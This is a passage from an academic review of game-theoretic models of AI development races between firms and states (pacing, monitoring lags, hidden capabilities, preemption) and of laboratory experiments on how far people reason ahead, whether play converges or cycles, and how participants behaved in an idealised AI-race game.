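If each firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is rational, the limit in the last row is 4.4 per cent. The firms don't need to trust each other much in this example, again because racing is so bad.

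Improving monitoring can make outcomes worse at first, then better. Suppose the chance that the rival is rational is 8.3 per cent. If monitoring has an average delay of two and a half years, the firms can stop together on an agreed date. If the delay falls to one year, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it falls to six months, stopping becomes possible again.

An agreement to improve monitoring slightly could backfire if nothing makes the firms act on time. A firm due to stop on the agreed date can instead keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, which protects it against a rival that never stops. If the rival is rational, waiting for proof is worth 5 times current annual profit when news of a stop takes two and a half years to arrive and almost 7 times when it takes one year, compared with 10 times for stopping on time. Faster news therefore reduces the profit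 a firm gives up by waiting, but if both firms wait, neither stops. If news is fast enough, however, a firm gains by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

### Slowing down without stopping

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms slow down and speed up again, as real developers can. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The hazard is zero while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold and positive above it. Here, racing means moving at speed 1, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

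A firm's profit grows at rate α from its own full-speed progress and falls at rate β from its rival's, with α greater than β. When both race, profits grow at α − β. When both pace, they grow at g(α − β). With a discount rate of r, the value of joint pacing, as a multiple of current annual profit, is

1 / (r − g(α − β))

Joint racing faces a hazard that may rise as capability pulls away from safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard* h, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. The value of joint racing is then

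1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

Joint pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that firms give up by pacing together. In one of their illustrations, with time converted to years, α is 20 per cent a year, β is 10 per cent, the discount rate is 30 per cent and safety advances at half of full speed. Joint pacing then pays if the effective hazard is at least 5 per cent a year. At a hazard of 9 per cent, pacing is worth 4 times current annual profit and racing is worth 3.45 times.

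This inequality compares two outcomes that the firms would have to choose together. It does not show that firms choosing separately will end up with the better one. There are three regions:

- Below 5 per cent, racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not.
- From 5 to 10 per cent, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 10 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing by both firms whatever happens is not.

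The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth and gets nothing back. If the rival slows down too, its slower progress does less damage, which is worth (1 − g)β. The range in which both outcomes are possible therefore exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. (These equilibria assume that the firms respond only to their current positions, but Fudenberg and Koh also obtain the lower cutoff with a strategy that punishes any past departure by racing for ever.)

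The cutoffs are high when an industry is growing fast. If a year of full-speed work doubled a firm's profit while its rival stood still, α would be about 0.69. If developing safely meant working at half speed, racing would remain an equilibrium up to an effective hazard of about 0.35, which is almost a 30 per cent chance of disaster a year.

Now suppose that the effective hazard is 9 per cent and that one firm, already at the safety threshold, is a year of full-speed work ahead and slows to half speed. In both the racing and the pacing equilibrium, its rival races and catches up after two years. In the pacing equilibrium, the rival then slows down too, and the leader's decision to slow down is worth 3.7 times its initial annual profit. In the racing equilibrium, the rival keeps racing, and the same decision is worth only 3.4 times that profit, slightly less than the 3.45 times from racing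 all along.

For the first two years, the two cases look the same to an observer. Someone who follows the chain of responses for only two steps would conclude that the rival exploits the slowdown, although in one case the rival intends to slow down too as soon as it catches up. The leader's choice depends on what it expects to happen at a later step, so a rival's first reaction is much weaker evidence than it seems.

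The rival will match a slowdown only if safety isn't too far behind. Suppose the hazard is 9 per cent a year whenever capability is above the threshold, and the two firms are level. They will pause together if safety needs less than about fifteen months to catch up; otherwise both prefer to race on. A slowdown may therefore succeed early in the race and fail later, even with the same two firms.

### Hidden capabilities

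Developers usually have more capable models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suppose that a model becomes visible only after a fixed lag, when the firm deploys it and it starts to generate profit and risk. Each firm paces unless it sees evidence that the other has sped up, in which case it races for ever.

With a lag of one year, a firm can work at full speed for a year before its rival notices. If working safely means advancing at half speed, the firm gains a lead of half a year's work over a rival that is still working safely, and keeps that lead when the rival starts to race. A longer lag makes racing first more tempting. The table uses the same numbers as before and a constant hazard above the threshold.

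| Effective hazard per year | Longest hidden lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 4% | None |
| 6% | 10 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

If profit growth, discounting and hazard were all five times as high, these lags would be one-fifth as long, so in the second row pacing would be sustainable only with a lag of about two months or less. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could shorten the lag or remove it. Either change always helps pacing here, unlike the small improvement in monitoring in *Racing to Ruin*, because neither firm suspects the other of being a type that races regardless. But shortening the lag does not guarantee pacing, because with any hidden lag, joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium however high the hazard. Neither firm can influence what the other does before its own restraint becomes visible.

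### When the danger cancels out

A much more pessimistic result appears in Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first circulated in December 2025. Two states are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. Deployment costs I. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs *each* state D. The state that deploys second gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

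- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels when a state compares them. A state prefers to deploy first whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs 1,000, the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the loser gets nothing. Each state then prefers to go first if the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the AGI is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the cost of catastrophe doubles, the upper limit rises to 512.5 and the lower limit stays at 12.5, so the region widens and no state is deterred.

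Tan's result depends on assuming that if one state holds back, its rival exploits the slowdown by deploying immediately, with the same chance of catastrophe. If the rival instead deploys with a probability of only 90 per cent, and nothing happens otherwise, the first state prefers to deploy only if the AGI is worth more than 37.5. At a probability of 50 per cent, the threshold rises to 137.5. Unlike in Tan's model, a larger catastrophe now deters deployment, because holding back might avoid it.

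Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference to timing. They model states that can still choose whether to start a race, whereas in his model the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default. But people who argue about a slowdown disagree about whether the rival would accelerate by default, so a model that assumes this can't settle their disagreement.

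A state is under more pressure to race if it believes its rival is less careful. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance, coming second adds 100 to its expected loss from catastrophe. This exceeds the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing. When both states think this way, they race out of fear of catastrophe. Sharing the prize reduces the pressure. In the original example, the loser would have to receive about 49 per cent of the value to close the suicide region.

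### One laboratory among several

Gan asks how much one laboratory can achieve alone when it has several rivals. In the model, each laboratory puts a constant share of its computing power into capability research. It benefits from finishing early because it discounts the future and because an early finish improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. If any laboratory causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything they have.

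Gan's main scenario has three laboratories and runs from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If each laboratory uses half of its computing power for research, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6 per cent. These numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, because the figures for racing come from the AI Futures Project and Gan chose the sensitivity of the contest to make the laboratories race at this speed.

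The gap is large because a lab that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the hazard and falls behind in the race. When all three slow down together, each reduces its share and none falls behind.

If one laboratory adopts the research share that the common rule would impose, its two rivals partly match the slowdown, cutting their own shares from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent if the rivals had not reacted. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the laboratory's own restraint, and this is only about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

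A small slowdown has a different effect, which Gan shows depends on how the prize compares with the value each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses. With N laboratories, rivals also slow down if the prize makes up more than (N − 2)/(N − 1) of the industry's total value, and speed up if it makes up less. This threshold is zero for two laboratories, one half for three, two thirds for four and three quarters for five. The main scenario has three laboratories and a prize worth half of the total, which is exactly the threshold, so rivals ignore a very small slowdown.

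When one laboratory slows down, each rival's chance of winning rises, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be cautious. With two laboratories, the slowdown also makes the contest more lopsided, so extra speed has less effect on who wins. With several, each rival starts with a low chance of winning, and the slowdown moves it closer to even odds, where extra speed has more effect. A slowdown that a single rival would match can therefore lead four rivals to speed up.

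In Gan's model, laboratories would slow to the jointly optimal pace if they all published all their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Information about capabilities raised the risk in the 2016 model, but teams in that model learn only who is ahead, whereas Gan's laboratories share the capabilities themselves. Gan notes that in practice laboratories publish with a delay and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

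### From two firms to many, and to states

Fudenberg and Koh explain that the backward argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms. A firm that stops at the latest date knows that the others will see it stop. Each of them can then reason the same way about the firms that remain, until one firm is left and prefers to stop. But the argument requires every firm to be rational and to trust that the others are. The hazard depends only on the leading firm, so it persists if even one firm never stops.

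In the example with a two-year delay, stopping first is the better choice if the single rival has at least a 17.4 per cent chance of being rational. With four independent rivals, the chance that all of them are rational would have to reach 17.4 per cent, so each would need about a 65 per cent chance of being rational. This rough calculation uses the payoffs from the two-firm example and leaves out the extra time news takes to reach everyone.

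The models also differ on whose work creates danger. In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, the hazard does not change if a firm that is behind slows down. If two firms are level, a slowdown by one reduces the hazard only if the other follows. In Gan's model, every laboratory adds to the hazard, so a slowdown has some benefit even if rivals ignore it. Gan's assumption fits accidents that could happen in any laboratory, such as losing control of a model during training. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits dangers that arise only when somebody crosses a new capability threshold.

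None of these three models includes a careless rival. The firms differ in how far they have progressed, but the same work is equally dangerous whichever firm does it. The models therefore can't represent the fear that a slowdown hands the lead to the least careful developer, although the linear model with unequal risk weights can.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest in both papers that their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, they note that a state has more to lose from a disaster than a company's future profits, which makes pacing easier to sustain. A state may also suffer more than a firm from its rival's progress. Suppose that β rises from 10 to 18 per cent a year in the example, while α stays at 20 per cent. Pacing together then becomes worthwhile once the effective hazard reaches only 1 per cent, because mutual racing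 brings each state so little.

Closer rivalry even makes pacing more robust to secrecy. At an effective hazard of 6 per cent, pacing can survive a hidden lag of two years and seven months instead of ten months, because each side has more to lose if the other finds out and starts to race. But racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 10 per cent, as before. Two closely matched states could therefore both gain a lot from pacing together, yet each would still race if it expected the other to.

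## Experiments with people on depth of reasoning, convergence and cycling

In most models of the AI race, firms work out an equilibrium and expect their rivals to do the same. Experimenters have tested how many steps of reasoning people take by paying them to play games in which each further step leads to a different choice. A person's choice shows roughly how many steps they took, and repeating the game shows whether the group's choices settle.

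### Guessing a fraction of the average

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people to choose a number from 0 to 100. The person closest to a set fraction of the average won 20 German marks, about $13 at the time. The fraction was two-thirds for 67 people and one-half for another 48. With two-thirds, someone who expects random guesses averaging 50 chooses 33. Someone who expects the others to choose 33 chooses 22. The next step gives 15, and further steps approach 0, the only equilibrium.

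A race to cut safety testing could have the same form. Suppose each AI developer wants to test its models for two-thirds as long as its rivals do on average. A developer that expects its rivals to test for 50 weeks plans to test for 33. If it expects them to test for 33 weeks, it plans to test for 22. In equilibrium, no developer tests at all.

In the first round, nobody chose 0 with either fraction. The average guess was 37 with two-thirds and 27 with one-half. Almost half of the guesses were close to the numbers reached by taking one or two steps from 50, which are 33 and 22 with two-thirds and 25 and 12.5 with one-half. Few people chose numbers in between, and at most a tenth took three or more steps. The clusters moved when the fraction changed, as we would expect if people were calculating from 50.

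Two steps was also about the right number. The best guess was about 25 when the target was two-thirds of the average and 13.5 when it was one-half, so a perfect reasoner who chose 0 would have lost.

Each group then saw all the guesses and played three more rounds. In one of the two-thirds sessions, the median guess fell from 33 to 20, 12.5 and 8. In the one-half sessions, more than half of the guesses were below 1 by the fourth round. People mostly kept reasoning to about the same depth, but from a lower starting point each round. If one counts steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was two in every round.

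Nagel explains the changes by a simpler rule. If someone's guess was too high a fraction of the last average, they choose a lower fraction next time, or a higher one if it was too low. About 73 per cent of the changes by people who hadn't just won followed this rule. Repetition therefore caused much of the fall in guesses that the theory attributes to deep reasoning. Developers that shortened their tests a little after each rival release could end up doing almost no testing, even if none of them foresaw it.

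Another 51 people played with a fraction of four-thirds. Here 0 is an unstable equilibrium, because any average above it makes people want to guess higher still, up to the limit of 100. The share of people choosing 100 rose from 16 per cent in the second round to 59 per cent in the third and 68 per cent in the fourth.

### Sharper measures of depth

Nagel's clusters leave some doubt about how people reasoned. Someone might rule out every number above 67, because no average could make such a number the best guess, then expect the remaining guesses to average 33 and also choose 22. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, tried to tell such explanations apart. They gave 88 students in California 16 different games, with a new partner each time and no feedback between games.

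Each player had a range of permitted guesses and a personal target, and earned more the closer their guess was to their target times their partner's guess. Suppose a player has a range of 300 to 900 and a target of 1.3, while the partner has a range of 100 to 500 and a target of 0.7. A level-1 player expects the partner to guess the middle of the partner's range, 300, and so guesses 390. A level-2 player expects the partner to guess 0.7 times 600, or 420, and so guesses 546. A level-3 player guesses 355, and the equilibrium guess is 300. Over 16 games, each way of reasoning produces its own pattern of guesses.

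Of the 88 students, 43 matched one of these patterns exactly in at least seven games, even though each guess could take hundreds of values. Twenty were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, and eight played the equilibrium. The other 45 were harder to classify. Costa-Gomes and Crawford argue that the 35 students who matched levels 1 to 3 understood the games and wanted to earn as much as possible, and that they departed from equilibrium because of what they believed about their partners, not because they were confused or generous.

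In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game with an obvious starting point and easy best responses. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The starting point is 20, the most tempting request. A player who expects 20 asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on down to 11. But the best response to 11 is 20, so the reasoning cycles and the only equilibrium is mixed.

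The players were 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The last column of the table gives the average payoff each request would earn against their choices.

| Request | Steps from 20 | Equilibrium share | Actual share | Average payoff (shekels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
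| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 11 to 15 | 5 to 9 | 25% | 14% | 11.0 to 16.2 |

About three-quarters of the students took one, two or three steps. Those who asked for less than 17 often said they had guessed, and only one described a chain of four steps. Six students wrote that the reasoning is circular, and they too stopped after at most three steps. This suggests that being unable to see further is not the only reason people stop. Against these opponents, a player who stopped at three steps earned the most. In two variants, Arad and Rubinstein made the starting point more attractive and made further undercutting free, and neither change led to deeper reasoning.

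These counts depend on where the analyst thinks the reasoning starts. Terri Kneeland's *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015) avoided most of this problem by using games with four players arranged in a ring. Each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and the next player's, and the last player has one option that is best whatever anyone else does. The game has two versions, which differ only in the last player's payoffs. The third player should respond to the difference if they think the last player is rational. The second player should respond only if they think the third player thinks so, and the first player needs one more order of belief.

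Kneeland found that 93 per cent of people were rational, meaning that they chose well when the best choice didn't depend on what others did. Seventy-one per cent also acted as if they believed that others were rational, 44 per cent went one order further, and 22 per cent went at least one more. A sizeable minority can therefore follow a longer chain of reasoning than most players in the 11–20 game did. But at each further order, between a quarter and a half of the people who had got that far went no further.

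The average number of reasoning steps across many games is harder to estimate. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to a large collection of games and recommended an average of 1.5 steps. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), Wright and Leyton-Brown used ten published data sets on two-player games and estimated the average at between 0.51 and 0.59 steps.

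An average of 0.55 would mean that 58 per cent of people do not reason about others at all, which is hard to reconcile with the results from the students in California. The figure is probably low partly because the model assumes that nobody above level 0 makes mistakes, so it can account for erratic choices only by placing more people at level 0. Wright and Leyton-Brown got their best predictions from models in which people reason a few steps and are less likely to make a mistake the more it would reduce their payoff.

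The disagreement matters when the choice between racing and holding back is close. In the earlier game where a developer wants to race only if its rival holds back, lowering the average number of reasoning steps from 1.5 to 0.55 switches everyone at level 5 and above from holding back to racing.

### Higher stakes and cleverer opponents

Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta treat depth as a choice in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016). In their model, a person takes another step if the likely gain is worth the effort of thinking. A person may also take fewer steps than they could because they think the opponent will stop sooner.

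Alaoui and Penta tested what affects people's depth of reasoning with a version of the 11–20 game in which two players who make the same request each get an extra 10. The chain of reasoning then ends at 11, because asking for 11 against an opponent who does the same earns 21, while asking for 20 earns only 20. When they raised the bonus for undercutting from 20 to 80, people made lower requests, meaning they took more steps of reasoning. They also divided students into two groups, by field of study or by test score, and told them which group their opponent came from. Students in the group expected to be better at such games took more steps against opponents from their own group than against opponents from the other.

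Two steps is therefore not a fixed limit on how far ahead people can reason. The stakes in AI are far higher than a few coins, so companies and governments may well think further ahead than students. But they will act on the extra steps only if they expect their rivals to do the same. A government that thinks a foreign rival is impulsive could stop after one step, even if its analysts have worked out six.

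### Whether groups settle on an equilibrium

In laboratory experiments, play has often settled faster with strategic substitutes, such as the outputs of Theocharis's sellers, than with strategic complements. The theorems give more reason to expect settling with complements.

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran compared strategic substitutes and complements in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2008). Small groups set prices over many rounds, and partway through the experimenters announced a change in the money supply that moved the equilibrium price. The groups reached the new equilibrium very quickly when prices were substitutes, but took much longer when they were complements. People expected prices near the new equilibrium in the first case and close to past prices in the second.

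A small calculation shows why mistakes persist when actions are complements and partly cancel when they are substitutes. Suppose half of a large group hasn't noticed that the equilibrium has changed and still chooses actions 10 units too high. The other half knows this and responds to the group average.

- If the response slope is 0.9, the informed half does best to stay 8.2 units too high as well. The average is then 9.1 units too high.
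- If the slope is −0.9, the informed half does best to go 3.1 units too low. The average is then only 3.4 units too high.

The informed people respond correctly in both cases, because their best response is to copy other people's mistakes when actions are complements and to offset them when actions are substitutes.

Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes and colleagues found a similar contrast in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009). Groups of six people forecast a price for 50 rounds and earned more for accurate forecasts. They knew roughly how the market worked but not the equations, which were, apart from small random shocks:

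positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

The equilibrium price is 60 in both markets, and the slopes are the same size, +0.95 and −0.95. If everyone forecast that the next price would equal the last one, an error of 10 would shrink to about 6 after ten rounds in either market. The only difference would be that the negative-feedback price would alternate between above and below 60.

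In the groups with negative feedback, the price soon settled near 60. In the groups with positive feedback, the forecasters quickly came to agree with one another, but the price swung slowly and often stayed well away from 60.

One reason is that people learn less from their errors in the positive-feedback market. If everyone there forecasts 70, the price comes out at 69.5. The forecasts earn almost the full reward, so nobody has much reason to change them. In the negative-feedback market, the same forecasts produce a price of 50.5, and everyone sees at once that their forecasts were far off.

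Adjusting forecasts cautiously also helps only in the market with negative feedback. If people move their forecasts halfway towards the last price in each round, an error of 10 falls below 0.01 after two rounds with negative feedback, but is still almost 8 after ten rounds with positive feedback.

People's caution may also explain why Theocharis's prediction of growing swings fails in the laboratory. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested it in *Stability of the Cournot process* (2002) with four sellers who chose their output at the same time, and saw no sign of such swings.

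Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko (2021), in *Learning in Two-Dimensional Beauty Contest Games*, ran 16 sessions of a guessing game in which each player chooses two numbers at once. They varied the feedback so that pure best responses would sometimes diverge. The groups still found the equilibrium when one part of the feedback would have made responses overshoot by more each round, but not when it would have carried them steadily further away in one direction. Cases (c) and (b) of the two-developer model differ in the same way.

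These results are consistent with Milgrom and Roberts, whose theorem sets no limit on how long play takes to reach its bounds, but they weaken the practical case for preferring complements. A race between AI developers might end before complementary responses settle. The usual worry about substitutes, that responses overshoot, depends on everyone moving all the way to a best response at once, which people seldom do.

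If pacing is a complement, these experiments suggest that rivals would be late to match a slowdown, and would at first slow by less than their own interests justify. If frontier work is a substitute, rivals would probably fill the gap quickly. The lack of a matching slowdown after six months therefore wouldn't show that none is coming, but rapid expansion by rivals in those months would be evidence against pacing.

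### The Mod Game

Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, studied the Mod Game, in which best responses never settle. The players were 123 psychology students at Indiana University, in 22 sessions of 2 to 10 people. The screen showed the numbers 1 to 24 in a circle. In each of 200 rounds, players had six seconds to choose a number, and they earned a point for every other player whose number was exactly one lower. The number 1 counted as one above 24. In 12 of the sessions, players instead earned a point for every other player whose number was exactly one higher. After each round, everyone saw all the choices and scores.

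The game works like rock-paper-scissors with 24 options. With only three options, moving one place round the circle looks the same as moving four, so an observer can't tell how far ahead a player was trying to get. Twenty-four options remove most of that ambiguity. In equilibrium, players choose each number with equal probability.

The players instead bunched together and moved around the circle as a group. They jumped an average of 4.7 places a round, so they circled about once every five rounds and almost 40 times in a session. About 53 per cent of jumps were within two places of the length of the player's previous jump. The groups also sped up over the whole session, by about 1.7 places a round.

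Over a whole session the players used all 24 numbers about equally often, much as the equilibrium predicts. The cycle is visible only in the order of the choices. Someone comparing AI developers' behaviour with a mixed equilibrium could miss a similar cycle by checking only how often each developer raced.

Cycling paid better than random play. A group earns the most in a round when half of its members choose one number and the other half choose the next, so it helps to know roughly which numbers the others will choose. As in Shapley's example, the players have little reason to want the cycle to end.

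Frey and Goldstone conclude that people reasoned about two steps ahead. They count a jump of two places as one step, so a jump of 4.7 places becomes 2.35 steps, which agrees with other experiments. This conversion is open to question. If a level-0 player repeats the last number, a level-1 player goes one place beyond it and a level-2 player goes two, so the same jump would be 4.7 steps, far more than most people took in the 11–20 game.

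Players probably did not work through the chain of reasoning from scratch in six seconds. Frey and Goldstone suggest that players learned the pace of their group and used the circle as a shortcut. They still think that players were reasoning about others, because players described such reasoning afterwards. Jumps of 1 to 11 places in the rewarded direction were also three times as common as jumps of 13 to 23, whereas people who merely copied the pace they saw could have settled on any speed.

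Not every group fitted the pattern. Two had a pace that was hard to distinguish from random, and another accelerated so much that by the end it was going round backwards. Frey and Goldstone left out sessions in which someone had repeated the same number for 25 rounds or more, but their main results hold with those sessions included. They paid participants an average of only $1.33 for about half an hour, which might explain careless play but doesn't obviously explain a regular and profitable cycle.

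In the Mod Game, anticipation seems to have kept the cycle going, which challenges the idea that thinking ahead makes play settle. Reinhard Selten proved in 1991 that, in a large class of games with mixed equilibria, anticipating others makes the equilibrium stable if people learn slowly enough.

### Cycles when everyone can see everyone else

Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins studied ordinary three-option games of this type in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2014). Each of eight players continuously earned money based on how their choice did against the whole group, and a coloured map showed which choices were paying best.

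When players could change their mix of options only gradually, the group's choices moved in clear cycles, in the direction standard learning models predict. The cycles were faster and more erratic when players could switch instantly, and weak or absent when everyone chose at the same time in separate rounds. In all three conditions, average play stayed fairly close to the Nash equilibrium.

Timing and visibility therefore affect cycling, as they did in the simulations of random games. AI developers need months or years to build data centres and train models, so they can't switch strategies instantly, and they can see much of what their rivals release. In both respects they resemble the players who cycled most clearly, but they would cycle only where their choices have the same circular structure, as when one side hides and the other inspects.

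### From students to companies and governments

Most of these players were students, but professionals have not always reasoned more deeply. Wright and Leyton-Brown point to evidence that even professional game theorists depart from Nash equilibrium. In the guessing games that Camerer, Ho and Chong collected, with fractions of about two-thirds, a group of chief executives guessed about 38 on average, portfolio managers about 24 and game theorists about 19. A guess of 38 is less than one full step of reasoning from 50. These averages depend partly on what players expected of others in their group, so they don't measure ability alone. In 2005 the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran the two-thirds game online with a prize of 5,000 kroner, and more than 19,000 guesses averaged about 33.

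Companies and governments also decide in teams. Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter's *The Decision Maker Matters* (2005) compared small groups with individuals in guessing games. The groups reasoned about as many steps ahead as individuals in the first round but learned faster in later rounds. This suggests a committee is no better prepared than one person for something that has never happened before, such as a joint pause by all the leading developers. It may have an advantage in decisions that come up repeatedly, such as when to release a model.

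A more basic limit is that the experimenter fixes the payoffs and usually tells the players what they are, so people differ only in how many steps ahead they reason. In AI strategy, much of the disagreement is about the steps themselves, including whether rivals would rather race or pace if everyone else paced. Someone who can reason four steps ahead in the 11–20 game might reason just as far about AI strategy but start from wrong assumptions about what rivals want. Laboratory players also never face a new fact halfway through that changes what everyone wants, whereas most of the steps in Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder were such facts.

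The number of steps is therefore the result that applies least well to companies. It changes with the stakes, the opponent and even the way the analyst counts. Comparisons between two versions of a game are more useful, because similar people play both, with the same pay and time to think. If positive feedback slows a group down when negative feedback doesn't, the difference can't come simply from the players being students. Companies might still differ from students in how they respond to each kind of feedback, but a critic would have to explain why.

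In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014), Emilie Hafner-Burton, Brad LeVeck and colleagues studied 92 members of the US policy elite and 509 university students. They measured how well participants anticipated others' responses over several steps, and asked them about hypothetical trade treaties. The deeper reasoners were more willing to ratify a treaty, by about twice the effect of adding an enforcement mechanism. This is a correlation about trade, so it doesn't show that teaching officials to think further ahead would win their support for an AI agreement. It does count against the fear that people who reason further ahead will always favour racing.

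## AI race games played by people and by language models

Experimenters have also paid people to play games presented as technology races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked each participant to run a company competing with one other company for technological supremacy. In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development, which correspond roughly to pacing and racing.

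### The rules and their equilibria

A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. In each round, the companies also earned 1 unit each if both chose safe and 2 units each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe company earned 2.4 units and the safe one earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that were level shared the prize.

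Only a player who won or tied for first place could lose everything, including their round earnings, because of unsafe work. A player who finished behind kept their round earnings. The probability of losing everything was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of the player's choices that were unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who chose unsafe work in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

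Within a single round, playing unsafe earns a player more whatever the rival does. Over a whole race, the best choice depends on the maximum risk, m. The table shows what the player on the left earns on average when each player uses one of two fixed strategies.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − m) | 68 × (1 − m) |

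Two safe players tie, so each gets half the prize plus nine rounds at 1 unit, which makes 59. An unsafe player who meets a safe one wins 100 plus 9 × 2.4, or 121.6, but keeps it only with probability 1 − m. This gives two thresholds:

- Always safe is a best response to itself if 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − m), so m must be at least about 0.515.
- Always unsafe is a best response to itself if 68 × (1 − m) is at least 5.4, so m must be at most about 0.921.

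Below 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe, and above 0.921, it is for both to be safe. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria, and the players would be better off in the safe one.

The 60 and 90 per cent treatments both fall in the middle range, but playing safe requires much more trust in the rival at 60 per cent. In that treatment, always safe is the better strategy only if the chance that the rival is always unsafe is below about 32 per cent. At 90 per cent, the threshold rises to 97 per cent.

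Strategies that react to the rival change these results. A player can choose unsafe once and then copy the rival's last move. Against an always-safe rival, this player stays half a step ahead and wins. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything and earns about 99 units on average instead of 59. Once players can use such strategies, always choosing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

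At 90 per cent risk, the equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who is always unsafe, this player finishes half a step behind and earns about 17 units without risk, compared with about 7 from also being always unsafe. Coming second is attractive here only because the winner alone bears the risk. It would lose this advantage if a disaster harmed everyone.

### How people responded to a rival

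Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices made from the second round onwards by 338 people. These players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent.

People were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, although the case for safety is much stronger at 90. The data also did not show that people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, affected their play. The researchers had predicted both effects. They also built a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. When payoffs strongly affect who imitates whom, the model predicts a sharp fall in unsafe play at high risk, which did not happen. The model fits the data best when payoffs have little influence and players often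 switch strategy at random.

The rival's last move mattered more. If the rival had just chosen unsafe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe next were about 2.3 times as high, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. This is a response slope of roughly 0.2. The slope is nearer 0.1 in the statistical model that the researchers had specified in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

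The slope is positive either way, so safe choices were weak strategic complements. In the two-developer model, slopes of 0.1 to 0.2 on both sides would turn a cut of one unit into a total fall of 1.1 to 1.25 units. But these slopes are associations, and the researchers warn that they don't directly measure the effect of a single safe move, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

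The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe, each extra step ahead went with about a quarter lower odds of choosing unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimate is reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again. One possible reason is that unsafe choices put players ahead, so the leaders include many who habitually choose unsafe.

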